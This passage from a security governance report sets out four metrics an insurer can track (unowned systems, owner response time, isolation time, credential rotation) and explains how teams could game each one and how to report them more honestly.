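Between exercises, the insurer can track four numbers. The sample values are again invented.

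| Measure | Definition | Sample value | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems without an owner | Systems with no named, current employee accountable for them, divided by all systems | 10 of 200, or 5% | Leave unknown systems off the list |
| Time to find an owner | From the start of the search until somebody who can act answers | Median of 6 minutes | Test only in office hours |
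| Time to isolate | From the event that should raise an alert until the machine loses its network connections | 14 minutes | Start the clock later |
| Share of credentials replaced on schedule | Credentials whose old version stopped working by the due date, divided by all that were due | 188 of 200, or 94% | Move the due dates |

The first measure, the share of systems without an owner, can look good because the inventory is incomplete. Suppose the inventory lists 200 systems and 10 have no owner, which is 5%. If the cloud bill and network records show 40 more systems, none with an owner, the true figure is 50 of 240, or 21%. A team can also list a shared mailbox as the owner, or a manager who has never heard of the system. Someone from another team should take the total from the bill, pick ten systems at random and ask the listed owners what they would do if their system had a serious flaw.

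Measurements of the time to find an owner can leave out failed searches. If eight of ten test calls reach somebody in six minutes and two reach nobody, the median for answered calls is still six minutes. The insurer should also report the share of calls that reached someone within 15 minutes, which is 80% in this example, and make half of the test calls at night or on weekends.

The reported time to isolate a machine depends on when the security team starts timing. In the earlier example, isolation took 14 minutes, but cutting the connections took only the last minute. A team that starts timing when the analyst gives the order can therefore report one minute without having become any faster. It could also lower its reported time by practising on machines that nobody minds losing, so the insurer should report the time for the inference server separately.

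Moving the due dates of the 12 late credentials raises the last measure from 94% to 100%. Changing dates this way can hide long delays. Microsoft's stolen key is an example, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this. By June 2023 the key was 27 months late by the original plan, though it might have counted as on time under a revised one. Reporting the age of the oldest working credential next to the percentage would reveal such delays. Under the definition, issuing a new credential on time doesn't count while the old one still works.

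Performance measures can also set executives against each other. In the interview *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching* (Zorz, 2026), Brian Blakley describes companies that judge the chief information officer on delivery and the CISO on avoiding losses. Both can meet their targets while the business suffers, for instance when one delivers a risky project on time or the other delays a useful one for little benefit. The best arrangement he has seen judges both on the percentage of critical projects that stay within agreed limits and whose serious risks somebody has dealt with or formally accepted. Blakley is reporting his own experience and gives no figures for incidents before and after the change.

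A weakness of his measure is that it counts a project as complete whether the insurer fixes the risks or an executive signs a form accepting them, and signing is easier. The insurer would score 90% for completing 18 of 20 projects, even if it had accepted the risks in 15 of those instead of fixing them. The insurer should therefore report accepted risks separately, with the name of the executive who signed and the date the acceptance expires.
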